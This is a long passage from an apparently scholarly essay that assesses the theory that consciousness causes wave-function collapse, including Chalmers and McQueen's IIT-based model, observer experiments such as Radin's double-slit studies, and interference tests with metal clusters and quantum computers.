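Chalmers and McQueen could defend their theory in a similar way. They concede that it looks complex, but describe its principles as "fairly simple": IIT assigns a Q-shape to each state, and superpositions of Q-shapes tend to collapse. If IIT supplied a general rule for Q-shapes, all the operators would follow from it, which would answer the charge that they are tailor-made for each system. But this defence depends on a completed quantum version of IIT, which Chalmers and McQueen assume and nobody has yet produced.

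A more serious difficulty is that a system's Q-shape depends on what the system would do if some of its units were in other states or if noise replaced their signals, whereas the mass near a point depends only on what is there. McQueen and colleagues trace the large number of operators to this dependence. In quantum mechanics, H determines how an isolated system would behave from any starting state, so the collapse terms for such a system would depend on H. In CSL, the two are independent. A law with this dependence is possible, but it would be quite unlike any law physicists now use.

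The theory also becomes harder to test. If interference disappeared in a complex system, experimenters would have to rule out ordinary decoherence and collapse due to gravity. The best evidence that consciousness was the cause would be that superpositions of less similar experiences disappeared faster, in the proportions the theory predicts. But McQueen and colleagues expect collapse to be observable only in fairly complex systems, and the Q-shapes of those systems and the distances between them would be extremely difficult to calculate.

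They suggest that the collapse law might track differences between experiences only roughly, as a single operator does in the dyad. The law would then be simpler, but superpositions of some similar experiences would also collapse quickly, so experimenters could no longer rely on the pattern to recognise the effect of consciousness.

McQueen and colleagues believe that the problem extends beyond IIT to any theory on which an experience depends on how a brain's neurons are connected as well as on which ones are active. A theory based only on the neurons' present activity could use one operator for each neuron, as the dyad can use one for each unit, so a brain with twice as many neurons would need only twice as many operators. How complicated the collapse law has to be therefore depends heavily on the theory of consciousness, and IIT requires an especially complicated law.

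### Problems shared with other collapse theories

Even with a satisfactory set of operators, the model would have three problems that affect collapse theories in general. Chalmers and McQueen mostly set these aside because they aim only to make the consciousness-collapse thesis about as viable as spontaneous collapse.

Collapse never quite finishes. As the squared amplitude of one term in a superposition approaches one, the changes become ever smaller, and the other term keeps a tiny "tail" of amplitude. In Schrödinger's dyad, the other term's squared amplitude typically shrinks as e^(−4λt), so it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ after a time of 10/λ. Pearle argues that an object can be "empirically here" even if a small part of its quantum state is elsewhere. Bassi, Dorato and Ulbricht argue in *Collapse Models* (2023) that collapse theories need a clear account of what they are about, and a defence like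 Pearle's depends on one.

On the consciousness-collapse thesis, the tail is itself an experience. Someone who sees a green screen still has a tiny amplitude for seeing a blue one. Defenders of many worlds hold that the size of an amplitude does not affect how real an experience is, so on their view a second person who sees blue would still exist. We saw that defenders of approximate resistance must count an experience as definite when nearly all the amplitude is on it, and the tails mean they must do this at all times.

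Confining a particle to a smaller region widens the range of its possible momenta, which raises its average energy. Pearle notes that particles' energy would become infinite if collapse gave them exact positions. CSL keeps the increase small because it uses the mass in a small region around each point rather than at the point itself, and because collapse is never complete.

Chalmers and McQueen leave out this kind of blurring because their operators refer to separate groups of units rather than points in a continuous space. But collapse onto Q-shapes is unlikely to conserve energy either. The average energy is guaranteed to stay the same only if the collapse operators commute with H, and a property whose operator commutes with H never changes under Schrödinger evolution. Experiences do change, so we should expect conscious systems to gain or lose some energy. Chalmers and McQueen accept that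 this limits how frequent and abrupt collapses can be, but think the energy change would be much harder to measure in a conscious system than in ordinary matter.

When two distant particles are entangled, the collapse of one immediately affects the state of the other. But according to relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so collapse seems to require one privileged point of view. A Q-shape raises the same issue on a small scale, because it depends on what all the units of a spread-out system are doing at one moment.

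Attempts to make collapse relativistic also make the energy problem worse. *Relativistic Collapse Model with Quantised Time Variables* (2025) explains that if noise adds energy to a system in one reference frame, similar noise adds arbitrarily large amounts of energy in others. Relativity treats all frames as equivalent, so the energy gain is infinite in every frame. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold has argued that a relativistic collapse theory must add a non-standard quantum ingredient to avoid creating energy out of empty space. A few such models exist, so relativistic collapse is possible in principle.

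*Wave Function Collapse, Lorentz Invariance, and the Third Postulate of Relativity* (2024) proposes a different collapse law compatible with relativity, though within a framework that is not fully relativistic. It expresses the hope that a complete version would remove both the small violations of energy conservation and the tails. Even if it did, Chalmers and McQueen would also need a relativistic version of integrated information before they could adopt the solution.

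## Experiments that use human observers

Researchers began testing the consciousness-collapse thesis on people long before Chalmers and McQueen wrote down a collapse equation. Some tested whether one person can sense that another has already looked at a quantum event. Others asked volunteers to concentrate on a beam of light and checked whether its interference pattern changed. Most of the planned tests found no effect, and the reported effects are disputed. We would learn less about Wigner's view from even a clear result than the experimenters hoped, because on that view people observe the same things wherever collapse happens.

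### Why ordinary results cannot locate collapse

Take von Neumann's chain again, this time with a detector D and a printed record R. If nothing collapses, a particle that starts in α|a⟩ + β|b⟩ leads to the state

α|a⟩|D_a⟩|R_a⟩ + β|b⟩|D_b⟩|R_b⟩

As we saw, someone who reads the record finds the same probabilities whether or not the detector has already collapsed the state. The same is true of any other test on the record, including one that uses a person's brain or behaviour as the measuring instrument.

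Take a test with two possible outcomes, yes and no. For instance, a volunteer glances at the printout and we check whether she presses a button within half a second. Let p_a be the chance of a yes when the record says a, and p_b the chance when it says b. If the detector has collapsed the state, the overall chance of a yes is

|α|²p_a + |β|²p_b

If nothing has collapsed before the test, the Born rule gives

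|α|²p_a + |β|²p_b + I

where I is an interference term. One factor in I is the overlap between the two states of everything that the test leaves out. This test leaves out the particle, and a particle at a is perfectly distinguishable from a particle at b, so the overlap is zero and I is zero too. With α = 0.6, β = 0.8, p_a = 0.9 and p_b = 0.2, the volunteer presses the button in time in 45.2% of trials, whether the detector caused the collapse or her own consciousness did.

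It makes no difference if she waits a year before she looks, or if a clock prints the time of detection, because the printed time just becomes part of each term. The quantity I can differ from zero only if the test is an interference experiment on everything that carries a trace of the result, including the particle, the detector and the surrounding air.

The proof assumes that the Schrödinger equation holds until collapse and that collapse follows the Born rule. Someone who drops either assumption can predict a difference, but they are then testing a different theory from Wigner's.

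### Two claimed refutations

In 2006 the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the physicist Klaus Hepp described a thought experiment in *Nature*. A person looks at Schrödinger's cat with one eye while a rapid series of faces appears to the other. The faces can keep the person from noticing the cat, although light from it still reaches the retina and the brain processes the signal. On the usual view, the superposition has ended by the time the light reaches the retina. If consciousness is necessary for collapse, the cat stays in superposition until the person becomes aware of it. Koch and Hepp found this unlikely and thought an experiment could in principle settle the question.

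No ordinary version of the experiment could distinguish the two views. Anyone who examines the cat afterwards will find it dead with the same probability on both views, and the probabilities of the person's reports will also be the same. A lamp that is either on or off would be a better example than a cat, because cats are presumably conscious and so, on the consciousness-collapse thesis, the cat would cause the collapse itself. A defender of the thesis already accepts that an unobserved lamp can be in a superposition of on and off. It is only slightly stranger for the lamp to stay in superposition after someone's retina has registered it without awareness.

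Roger Carpenter and Andrew Anderson went further in the same year, concluding from an actual experiment that a measuring device such as a Geiger counter collapses the state before anyone is conscious of the result. Okon and Sebastián disputed the design in 2016, and the calculation above supports their objection. A Geiger counter's clicks, and everything people later do in response, have the same probabilities whether the counter or a person causes the collapse. To show that the counter caused it, Carpenter and Anderson would have needed an interference test on the counter.

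### Can a second observer tell whether the first has looked?

In *Wave-packet reduction as a medium of communication* (1977), Hall, Kim, McElroy and the philosopher Abner Shimony reported an attempt to use collapse to send a message. Two electronic counters registered decays from the same radioactive source. One observer chose whether to look at the first counter, and a second observer, at the other counter, tried to tell whether the first had looked. No message got through, and the experimenters concluded that this cast doubt on the idea that a mind causes collapse.

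Their conclusion depends on the extra assumption that a state someone else has already collapsed feels different to the next observer from one still in superposition. Wigner's view does not imply this. If the first observer looks, her consciousness collapses the state and the second observer sees the result she saw. If she doesn't look, the second observer collapses the state himself, with the same probabilities. He cannot tell the two cases apart, so Wigner would have predicted the null result.

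The psychologist Dick Bierman published a refined version in 2003. In the original, only microseconds separated the two observations, which is far too short for the first observer to become conscious of anything. Bierman lengthened the gap to one second. He also stopped relying on the second observer's conscious judgement and recorded the early electrical response of his brain, from the period before he became aware of the event. Bierman reported that these responses differed according to whether the first observer had looked, with a p-value below 0.02. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect.)

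Bierman took this as support for the thesis. But an early brain response is another measurement of a record, so its probabilities should not depend on whether someone has already looked. A real difference would mean the Born rule or the Schrödinger equation fails in a way Wigner never proposed. It would also let the first observer send messages by choosing when to look. If the two people shared entangled particles and stood far enough apart, those messages could travel faster than light. A single p-value near 0.02 is very weak evidence for such a large departure from established physics.

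Lucido's *Do Cats Collapse the Wave Function?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to subliminal priming, in which a word or image shown too briefly to notice still changes how quickly people respond to what follows. Radioactive decay determined which primes participants received, and an experimenter looked at some of the primes beforehand. Lucido expected the unobserved primes to remain in superposition and to affect reaction times differently from the observed ones, and he interprets his results as support for conscious collapse.

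The prediction does not follow from the thesis. Suppose participants typically react in 500 milliseconds after a matching prime and 540 after a mismatched one. A participant who receives an uncollapsed prime enters a superposition of having received each kind. The typical reaction takes 500 milliseconds in one term of the superposition and 540 in the other, and neither term contains an intermediate time. Over many trials, the experimenter should therefore record the same mixture of fast and slow responses for both sets of primes.

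The physicist Paul Kwiat and his group planned to compare how people respond to photons in a superposition and to photons in classical states. "If you trust quantum mechanics, then there should be no difference," he said in *Scientific American*'s *The Human Eye Could Help Test Quantum Mechanics*. Any reliable difference would be evidence that quantum mechanics is wrong somewhere, and the experimenters would then have to find out whether the retina, the brain or consciousness was responsible.

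### Attention and the double slit

The best-known experiments with human observers come from Dean Radin, a parapsychologist at the Institute of Noetic Sciences (IONS) in California. In his 2012 study, a laser shone through two slits onto a camera. Volunteers followed computer prompts to direct their attention towards the slits or relax. Radin expected the interference pattern to weaken while they concentrated, and reported that it did. A later estimate from his group put the change in brightness at about 0.001%.

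The experiment is based on the idea that observation destroys interference, as a stray atom does when its state comes to depend on the photon's path. But Radin's volunteers received no light from the slits, and nothing in their brains varied with a photon's path. The only information that could physically reach them was where the light had landed on the camera. If consciousness collapses that record, it selects definite landing places without changing the interference pattern.

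Wigner's view predicts normal interference whether the volunteers concentrate or daydream. The Born rule already fixes the brightness of every fringe if nothing disturbs the light on its way. For attention to change the pattern, the mind would have to influence light in some additional way that is not part of the Born rule or Wigner's proposal. A null result therefore doesn't count against Wigner's view, and a positive result would be evidence for the additional influence.

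Pallikari criticised the 2012 optical set-up soon after Radin published it. Pallikari's later paper, *Did Attention Really Collapse the Photon Wavefunction?*, reports inconsistencies among the set-up's stated parameters. The most thorough check used an experiment that Radin himself ran.

### A controlled study and its disputed false positive

A private foundation that had helped fund the 2012 study commissioned Radin to repeat the work under stricter rules. His team collected the data in 2012 and 2013, and encryption kept the results hidden until the planned analysis was complete. Walleczek and von Stillfried (2019) published the results in *False-Positive Effect in the Radin Double-Slit Experiment on Observer Consciousness*. Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Walleczek was scientific director of the foundation that paid for the experiment, and Radin's team says it held back the results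 at Walleczek's request.

Twenty-five people took part in ten sessions each. Each session contained 20 trials, each made up of two 30-second periods. The computer presented four kinds of trial in random order: concentrate then relax, relax then concentrate, concentrate twice, and relax twice. The brightness measure was expected to be lower during concentration, so only the first two kinds should have shown a difference between their two periods, in opposite directions. The team also ran 250 sham sessions, which repeated the sequences with no volunteer present. The real and sham sessions together produced 10,000 trials, or 1,250 of each kind in each condition.

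With volunteers present, neither of the predicted differences appeared. But in sham trials labelled "concentrate then relax", brightness was about 0.016% lower in the first period (p = 0.021). This would have counted as a success for the hypothesis if a volunteer had been in the room. The difference was about 16 times larger than the claimed effect of consciousness. Walleczek and von Stillfried concluded that the apparatus or the analysis has a hidden bias that could explain the earlier positive reports.

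Radin, Wahbeh and colleagues (2020), in a commentary with the same title, replied that the false positive was probably due to chance. The study included eight comparisons, four with volunteers and four without. If each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. After Radin's team applied a standard correction for multiple comparisons, none of the eight results was significant. Walleczek and von Stillfried (2020) answered in *Response* that no correction is appropriate, because each comparison had its own data and prediction.

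Both positions seem too strong. Only two of the sham comparisons are relevant, because only those two could have imitated the predicted effect. The chance that at least one of them would give a p-value as low as 0.021 is 1 − 0.979², or about 4%. If all eight comparisons count, the chance is about 16%. The sham result is a reason to suspect that the apparatus is biased, but it does not prove it. Walleczek and von Stillfried also describe the false-positive rate as 50%, but this is only one comparison out of two.

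The null result with volunteers is also weak evidence against a very small effect. In the sham trials, the standard error of the average difference was 0.0085%. If the trials with volunteers were equally noisy, a true effect of 0.001% would have been about an eighth of the standard error, and the experiment would almost certainly have missed it. Testing for an effect that small would require hundreds of times as many trials and equipment with a bias smaller than the effect.

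The two sides also disagree about whether the experiment found another kind of effect. Radin and colleagues say that the analysis program also tested for changes in variance (how widely the measurements scatter), and that one such test remained significant after correction. Walleczek and von Stillfried reply that Radin added this test to the program years after the planned analysis was finished. Radin's team later published its own account, *Psychophysical interactions with a double-slit interference pattern* (2021), which calls its evidence "exploratory" and states, as Walleczek and von Stillfried do, that the planned analysis found no effect.

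### How strong is the combined record?

Radin and colleagues put more weight on the whole series of experiments. They count 28, of which their group ran 16 and other groups ran 12. Eleven were significant at the 5% level. If each experiment had a 5% probability of reaching that level by chance, the probability of eleven or more doing so would be less than one in ten million.

This calculation is correct, but it depends heavily on the assumed 5% rate of false alarms. Radin's team acknowledges that some of the experiments were exploratory, and a researcher who can choose among several analyses after seeing the data will find a "significant" result far more than 5% of the time. If the true rate were 30%, eleven or more successes would turn up by chance about one time in five. A rate near 30% is plausible, since Radin himself objects that eight uncorrected tests produce a false alarm 34% of the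 time. A small bias in the equipment could raise the rate further, and repeating the experiment with similar equipment would not remove that bias.

Independent work has not strengthened the evidence for Radin's claimed effect. In 2019, Nicolas Tremblay reanalysed data from Radin's earlier experiments and found anomalies in the control sessions as well as in those with people. Gabriel Guerrer attempted a replication in São Paulo. His formal experiments gave no significant results, and he found effects only with analyses he chose afterwards.

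Radin and Delorme, in *Psychophysical Effects on an Interference Pattern in a Double-Slit Optical System*, responded to such findings by changing the hypothesis. For their two-year online experiment, they had predicted a shift in one direction when people paid attention, and a web server regularly simulated a participant for comparison. They then reanalyzed the data for changes in variance and considered whether mind-wandering could be responsible. The new hypothesis may be a sensible idea for a new experiment, but it cannot support the original prediction. It is also harder to test, because temperature changes and unstable lasers increase variance too.

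*Observer Influence on Quantum Interference* (Radin, 2025) describes a more careful design, in which 47 people experienced in focusing their attention each received an optical device. They watched a signal based on one part of an interference pattern while the device recorded another part that nobody observed. The combined data supported none of the three preregistered hypotheses. An exploratory analysis, however, found that interference declined over time in the observed part compared with the unobserved part (p = 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁴). The same comparison showed no such decline when nobody was watching.

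A p-value this small makes chance an unlikely explanation if the statistical model is right, but it does not identify the cause. Walleczek and von Stillfried give the example of physicists who reported in 2011 that neutrinos travelled faster than light. The neutrino result was statistically very strong and had held up for years before the physicists traced it to a small equipment fault. In Radin's experiment, something that accompanies watching, such as body heat or the electronics of the feedback signal, might affect one part of the pattern more than the other. Radin himself discusses environmental explanations. The obvious next step is to register the decline as a prediction and have another laboratory look for it.

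### The 2026 announcement

On 22 September 2026, IONS announced a new experiment. *Does the Mind Shape Reality?* (Aroa, 2026) says the results hint that consciousness may solve the measurement problem and may even affect the past. These are the institute's claims about its own work, and no independent finding supports them yet.

A low-noise laser shines through a diffraction grating, which splits the beam into separate spots, and sensors record the brightness of two of them. The experiment tests whether a recording stays undecided until someone looks at it. The accompanying paper's title describes a preregistered test of a "retrocausal" effect (a later event affecting an earlier one) with human and AI observers.

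Aroa presents the experiment as combining Wigner's view with the physicist John Wheeler's "delayed choice". In a delayed-choice experiment, the experimenter decides how to measure a photon after it has entered the apparatus but before anything has recorded it. Once a sensor has stored a brightness value, the experimenter can decide only who reads the file and when.

The consciousness-collapse thesis allows an unread file to be in a superposition of different brightness values. But the file is a record like the printout, so whoever opens it should find each value with the usual probability. It should not matter whether a person or an AI system opens it first, even if only one of them is conscious. If the brightness depended on who later read the file, the Born rule would be wrong, and so would Wigner's view as he stated it.

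An outside laboratory could check the claim fairly easily. It could seal the recordings, pick at random which ones a person would view, and have someone who did not know which had been viewed compare the two groups using a method fixed in advance. Both standard quantum mechanics and Wigner's view predict that the groups will not differ.

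## Interference tests with molecules and quantum computers

Physicists can locate collapse by running an interference test on the system suspected of causing it, whereas experiments with human observers produce records with the same statistics wherever collapse happens. If a detector or a computer shows interference between two of its own states, it has not collapsed them. Physicists have run such tests on clusters of thousands of atoms, and quantum computers rely on interference to work. These results count against a consciousness-based model only if the superposed states differ in the property that the model says triggers collapse.

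### How the test works

Suppose we suspect that some property causes collapse. We prepare a system in an equal superposition of two states that differ in that property, isolate it and wait for a time t. Then we recombine the two parts, as the second half-silvered mirror did for the photon, and repeat the experiment many times while varying the phase between them. The contrast of the interference is

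V = (max − min)/(max + min)

where max and min are the highest and lowest counts. Collapse at a rate Γ reduces the contrast by a factor of e^(−Γt). Ordinary decoherence reduces it too, so if that happens at a rate γ,

V = V₀e^(−(Γ + γ)t)

where V₀ is the contrast without either effect.

The measurement gives only the sum of Γ and γ. High contrast after a long wait therefore sets an upper limit on Γ, but low contrast proves very little. Sebastian Pedalino, a physicist at the University of Vienna, spent two years "looking at flat lines" before he saw interference in metal clusters, according to Live Science's *Physicists push thousands of atoms to a 'Schrödinger's cat' state*. The lines were flat because his apparatus was not yet good enough, not because he had discovered collapse.

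To show that Γ is greater than zero, experimenters must vary the two rates separately. They can lower the temperature and gas pressure and check whether the loss of contrast disappears or levels off. They can also reverse part of the system's evolution halfway through, which undoes the effect of slowly changing stray fields but not of rapid collapse noise. The most informative comparison would use two devices with the same parts and surroundings, only one of which has the property suspected of causing collapse. If only that device lost contrast, air or stray light would be an unlikely cause.

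Zeng, Bassi and colleagues (2026), in *Precision tests of nonlinear and stochastic modifications of quantum mechanics*, plan to test continuous spontaneous localization (CSL) by varying the spacing between ultracold caesium atoms in narrow tubes of light. If CSL is correct, they expect the gas to lose atoms fastest at one spacing, whereas heating by the equipment should produce no such peak.

### Metal clusters in two places at once

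When Chalmers and McQueen wrote their paper, the largest objects to have shown interference were molecules of about 2,000 atoms, in a 2019 experiment. In *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues (2025) reported interference in clusters of 5,000 to 10,000 sodium atoms, each about 8 nanometres wide with a mass of around 170,000 hydrogen atoms. The team cooled the source to 77 kelvin and flew the clusters through a very good vacuum. Rock-Torcivia (2026) explains in *Research team shows nanoparticles adhere to quantum mechanics* that these steps limit decoherence from heat and collisions with gas.

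The clusters passed through three gratings made of ultraviolet light, each a pattern of bright and dark bands 133 nanometres apart:

1. The first grating removed clusters that crossed its bright bands, so the rest had to pass through narrow dark strips. Confining a cluster to a strip makes its sideways momentum uncertain. By the second grating, its quantum state had spread over more than ten times its own width.
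2. The second grating shifted the phase of the state by different amounts at different positions.
3. The parts of the state then interfered and formed a striped pattern at the third grating. The team moved this grating sideways and counted the clusters that got through.

The contrast was only about 0.10. Clusters that followed ordinary paths could also have produced stripes, because the gratings would cast shadows and act as lenses. The team therefore varied the second laser's power and compared the contrast with quantum and classical predictions. Only the quantum predictions fitted the results well. Clusters more than twice as heavy gave a contrast of 0.66, but the two predictions agree at that mass, so this is not yet evidence of superposition. Pedalino and colleagues calculate that slowing the clusters from 160 to about 25 metres per second would make the test decisive even above a million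 atomic mass units.

The experiment also gives a rough upper limit on Γ. To fit the data, the team multiplied the predicted contrast by 0.78 to allow for vibration, misalignment and decoherence. The flight between the outer gratings took about 12 milliseconds. If collapse caused the entire loss, then e^(−Γt) = 0.78 and Γ is about 20 per second. A superposition of positions would then last around 50 milliseconds, or longer if some of the loss had other causes.

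The team uses the same cautious approach to calculate "macroscopicity", which measures how strongly an experiment limits possible changes to the Schrödinger equation. The clusters score 15.5, and each extra point means a test ten times as strong. The University of Vienna's *Record in Quantum Macroscopicity* estimates that an electron would have to stay in superposition for 80 million years to reach a score of 15.4.

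The Vienna result is a record for matter-wave interference, but whether it is the largest superposition ever made depends on what "large" means. Yadin and Fadel (2026) argue in *Macroscopic quantum coherence and entanglement in mechanical systems* that physicists need to define a macroscopic quantum state before they can compare experiments. Pedalino and colleagues mention a vibrating crystal with an effective mass of 16 micrograms, trillions of times that of a cluster, but its superposition covered only about a thousandth of the width of a proton. In September 2026, Starr reported another record in *Physicists Created a Record-Breaking Schrödinger's Cat With Some of The Weirdest Atoms*, this one in a field where researchers try to push the superposed states further apart.

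Chalmers and McQueen take the 2019 result to show that if position, mass or charge triggers rapid collapse, it does so only in objects of more than 2,000 atoms. The new clusters raise that figure. But neither experiment is much of a test of a model in which Q-shape triggers collapse. The two parts of a cluster's superposition differ in the cluster's location but not in the internal arrangement of its atoms. Even if the cluster were conscious, it would have the same Q-shape in both places, so nothing in the model would make it collapse. By the same reasoning, a person in a sealed, windowless capsule could be in two places at once without being in a superposition of experiences.

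The sodium clusters are more relevant to Kremnizer and Ranchin's model, in which collapse makes positions definite at a rate that depends on quantum integrated information. Their model would have to give a cluster a collapse rate below about 20 per second.

### Why the quantum Fredkin gate is not enough

A test of the Q-shape model needs a superposition of states with different Q-shapes, and two qubits may be enough. A qubit is a quantum system that can be in state |0⟩, state |1⟩, or any superposition of the two. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested the Fredkin gate to Chalmers and McQueen. This gate swaps two bits, A and B, if a control bit is 1 and leaves them unchanged if it is 0.

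In the quantum version, the control can be in a superposition. If A starts as 1 and B as 0, the gate can produce

(|0⟩|10⟩ + |1⟩|01⟩)/√2

where the control comes first. A and B are now in a superposition of having swapped and not having swapped.

Patel and colleagues built a quantum Fredkin gate in 2016, and their results indicated that the superposition survived. Chalmers and McQueen argue that this does not refute their model, because the gate has no feedback. Bits A and B pass through it, and neither output returns to influence the other bit. In integrated information theory (IIT), networks in which signals only move forward typically have a Φ of zero, so the theory gives no reason to expect collapse.

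A pair of units can also have a nonzero Φ without feedback, if both receive a signal from the same earlier unit and both send signals to the same later one. Chalmers and McQueen suggest that a quantum computer could test this arrangement too.

Most quantum feedback is unsuitable for this purpose because it involves measuring a system and using the result to control it, and ordinary quantum mechanics already predicts collapse when the measurement happens. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd described coherent feedback, in which the controller is itself a quantum system and nobody measures anything. In one of his examples, pulses swap the states of two trapped ions by transferring the first ion's state to a shared vibration, exchanging it with the second ion's state, and returning the second ion's old state to the first.

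Chalmers and McQueen propose putting the pulses into a superposition of causing this swap and not causing it. They acknowledge that someone could deny that the ions have the required Φ, since the pulses and the vibration help carry out the swap. The collapse equation also does not yet cover cases like this one, where the two ions are connected in one term of the superposition and unconnected in the other. The Fredkin gate would have the same problem even with feedback. We could count the control as a third unit to make the connections fixed again, but we would then have to calculate the Q-shapes of all three units together.

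### A circuit for Schrödinger's dyad

McQueen and colleagues avoid this problem with a circuit that always swaps. They insist that in quantum mechanics only the states of systems can be in superposition, not the gates that act on them. Their design uses the crossed optical cables described earlier, with horizontal polarisation as 0 and vertical polarisation as 1:

1. A horizontally polarised photon enters at place A and a diagonally polarised one enters at place B. Diagonal polarisation is an equal superposition of horizontal and vertical, so the pair is in the state (|00⟩ + |01⟩)/√2.
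2. The cables cross, and the two places exchange polarisations. The state is now (|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2, which is Schrödinger's dyad.
3. The cables loop back and the exchange repeats. The polarisation at each place now depends on the polarisation at the other place one step earlier, which is the feedback that the Fredkin gate lacks.

We could test for collapse by removing the photon that started with diagonal polarisation from the loop after a time t and sending it through a diagonal filter. It would always pass if there were no collapse or decoherence, and would pass with probability ½(1 + e^(−Γt)) if collapse occurred at a rate Γ. We could repeat the experiment with cables that run side by side and never cross. Each place would receive its own polarisation back, so the pair would no longer be integrated, but ordinary disturbances in the cables should be nearly the same. If the photon passed less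 often with the crossed cables, that would be evidence for the model.

McQueen and colleagues present the circuit as a blueprint and do not report that anyone has built it. The main practical limit is that cables absorb light. In good optical fibre, a photon typically survives for about a tenth of a millisecond. If we could detect a failure rate of one in a hundred at the filter after that time, we would notice collapse at rates of 200 per second or higher.

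The model also has to specify which polarisations are definite experiences. McQueen and colleagues assume horizontal and vertical, but no direction in space is special, and a diagonal polarisation becomes horizontal if we turn the apparatus. A careful test would therefore use diagonal polarisation in some runs and circular polarisation in others. No pair of definite states includes both, so collapse would affect at least one of them.

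I expect the photons to pass the filter as standard quantum mechanics predicts. The two photons never touch, and experimenters routinely send polarised photons through optical fibre without any sign that a second photon nearby disturbs them. This result would refute fast collapse based on the Q-shapes of IIT 3.0, if the places count as units. It would not affect a collapse law based on IIT 4.0, because all four states of the dyad are the same experience under that version.

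### Would large quantum computers fail?

A universal quantum computer could run any quantum circuit, however large, with errors as rare as we liked. Some circuits would put highly integrated networks of qubits into superpositions of very different Q-shapes. On Chalmers and McQueen's model, such a superposition would collapse during the calculation, destroying the interference that produces the answer. McQueen and colleagues conclude that the model predicts that universal quantum computing would break down. They add that the model is therefore a possible response to the Local Friendliness theorem, a recent extension of the Wigner's friend argument that assumes such computers are possible.

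Collapse would not necessarily prevent quantum computing. Qubits already suffer from decoherence, so engineers spread the information in one qubit across many, which lets them repair errors that affect a few at a time. Rare collapses of single qubits would be one more source of repairable errors. Collapses would defeat error correction if they were too frequent or affected large groups of qubits together. The Q-shape model allows for the second possibility, because many of its collapse operators refer to groups of units.

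Existing quantum computers show no obvious sign that collapse is causing errors. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 superconducting qubits. Its engineers spread one qubit's information across 9, then 25, then 49 qubits, and the error rate roughly halved at each step. Collapse that grew quickly with the number of qubits would have pushed the error rate up. In 2025, Quantinuum introduced Helios, a computer with 98 trapped ions. That same year, physicists at Caltech held about 6,100 atoms as qubits, with superpositions that lasted around 13 seconds.

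The Caltech result is strong evidence against any theory in which a single atom's state quickly collapses by itself. It has little bearing on IIT, because thousands of atoms that don't influence one another have no integrated information as a whole. Willow's qubits do interact, but conventional electronics measure many of them about every microsecond, so its error correction relies on measurement rather than coherent feedback. To test the Q-shape model with either machine, someone would have to identify the machine's physical units and show that their Q-shapes differed across a superposition.

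A general-purpose quantum computer can come closer to the dyad by repeatedly swapping two qubits while one is in a superposition. Swapping is a routine operation, and these machines would not work if it destroyed superpositions quickly. But outside pulses cause each swap, so a supporter of the model could object, as with Lloyd's ions, that the qubits do not influence each other in the way IIT requires.

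I think existing quantum computers rule out rapid collapse in qubits generally and make it unlikely in very small integrated systems. They don't yet refute the combination of IIT 3.0 and fast collapse. Chalmers and McQueen expect some feasible quantum computation to involve a superposition of Q-shapes, and they call it "foolhardy" to bet against superpositions in larger and larger systems.

### Can the theory survive a negative result?

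If Schrödinger's dyad showed full interference, Chalmers and McQueen could, for example, say that a system is conscious only if its Φ exceeds some threshold, or change the definition of Φ so that simple systems score zero. This is reasonable if the threshold has independent support, such as evidence about which patients or animals are conscious. But if supporters merely raise the threshold after every negative result, no experiment on a machine can count against their theory.

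Another response is to make collapse slower. Chalmers and McQueen describe a version in which superpositions of simple experiences last a long time and those of human experiences collapse quickly, much as CSL collapses particles slowly and pointers quickly. Suppose that superpositions of clearly different human experiences collapse in a tenth of a second, a million times faster than those of the dyad. The dyad's superposition would then last more than a day, but the photons in the proposed circuit would be gone within a millisecond.

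A slow-collapse model can still be testable if it sets a minimum collapse rate. *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues, 2025) describes how physicists set one for CSL. They require a superposition of a barely visible graphene disc to collapse within about 10 milliseconds, roughly the time resolution of the human eye. This gives a lower limit on the collapse rate λ, and experiments can search the range above it.

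For the Q-shape model, we could require different human experiences to collapse just as quickly. But to work out what this implies for a small device, we would need to compare its Q-shapes with those of a human brain, which nobody can calculate. Until someone can, supporters can always choose a value of λ too small for any given laboratory test to detect.

Supporters could also replace IIT with another theory of consciousness. Chalmers and McQueen think fast collapse fits best with theories on which only fairly complex systems are conscious. It fits badly with panpsychism, the view that even very simple things have some consciousness, because simple things readily show interference. A theory on which consciousness requires something like a brain would be compatible with every experiment so far, but a decisive test would have to wait until physicists could perform interference experiments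 on a whole mind.

An interference experiment therefore always tests the consciousness-collapse thesis together with a theory of consciousness and a collapse rate. Joint tests like this are common in science and do not make the thesis untestable. But if its supporters leave both the theory and the rate open, they can change either one to fit any result, and the thesis becomes untestable in practice.

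### Searches for heat and radiation

Physicists can test slow collapse without an interferometer. In CSL, collapse keeps giving particles small random pushes, which should warm matter slightly and make charged particles emit radiation. Aprile and colleagues looked for that radiation with XENONnT, a dark matter detector in Italy that uses 5.9 tonnes of liquid xenon, and found no significant excess of X-rays. If the collapse noise is equally strong at all frequencies, this result excludes CSL's original parameter values for the first time, including the collapse rate of 10⁻¹⁶ per second.

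If the noise has no high frequencies, it cannot produce X-rays, and the limit disappears. Zeng and colleagues compare the main limits on λ when the collapse law measures mass over regions about a hundred-thousandth of a centimetre across:

| Evidence | Upper limit on λ (per second) | Still holds without high-frequency noise? |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | no |
| Heat in the cold crystals of the CUORE experiment | 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | no |
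| Heat given off by Neptune | 6.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | no |
| Vibration of a very cold, layered cantilever | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | yes |

The limits also depend on the collapse law. *Exploring the Effects of Mass Dependence in Spontaneous Collapse Models* (2025) examines laws in which collapse depends on mass in other ways. For one of these laws, over part of the possible range, the radiation limit is much weaker than the limits from gravitational-wave detectors. Finster and Paganini (2025), in *A Collapse Mechanism Without Heating*, derive a collapse model that produces almost no heat.

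None of these limits applies directly to the Q-shape model. CSL acts on the positions of particles in all matter, including xenon and Neptune, whereas the Q-shape model acts only on conscious systems in a superposition of different experiences. Even then, collapse need not release heat. In the two-photon circuit, horizontally and vertically polarised photons have the same energy, so collapse to either polarisation adds none. The limits would matter if IIT implied that ordinary matter is full of tiny conscious systems whose collapse disturbs the positions of their particles. They also matter for Kremnizer and Ranchin's model, although the predicted heat would depend on the material's integrated information.

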